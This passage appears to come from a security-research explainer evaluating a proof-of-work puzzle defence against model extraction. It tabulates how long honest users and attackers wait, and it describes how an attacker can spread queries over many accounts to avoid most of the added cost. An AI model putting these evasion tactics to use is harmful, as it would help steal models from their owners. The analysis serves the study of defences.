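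| Source of the queries | Queries | Time without puzzles | Time with puzzles | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers, sent at random | 24,000 | 833 s | 859 s | 95.6% |
| House numbers, MixMatch attack | 8,000 | 278 s | 286 s | 97.2% |
| Unrelated photographs | 24,000 | 833 s | 33,413 s | 92.5% |
| Artificial images | 2 million | 68,355 s | 330,769 s | 95.3% |

The first row represents an honest customer. A model trained on the answers that customer received would be 95.6 percent accurate, close to the target's 96.2 percent. The MixMatch attacker took only 3 percent longer than before and made the most accurate copy. The defence therefore mainly slows attackers who lack suitable images, and even they needed only about nine hours of computing time to make a copy with 92.5 percent accuracy.

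Opening several accounts could make the puzzles much easier. The required time grows roughly as 1.0075^x, where x is the customer's excess over a typical user. This factor is about 1,760 for an excess of 1,000 and 2.1 for an excess of 100, so an attacker who spreads the same queries over ten accounts would avoid nearly all of the added time. Dziedzic and colleagues argue that the attacker still has to solve puzzles on every account. They suggest setting the puzzle difficulty separately for each query to remove the advantage, but leave building and testing this to future work.

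They offer no theorem about the total computation needed for extraction. If the hash has no shortcut, an attacker who needs N answers has to make about N × 2^k attempts, but a lower bound on N still has to be proved for the kind of copy the attacker wants. For exact recovery of the billion incompressible weights, the counting argument gives such a bound. With k = 20, each answer takes about a million attempts, so 963,000 answers take about 10^12. A machine that makes a billion attempts per second would finish in 17 minutes, while a customer whose device makes a million per second would wait about a second for every answer.
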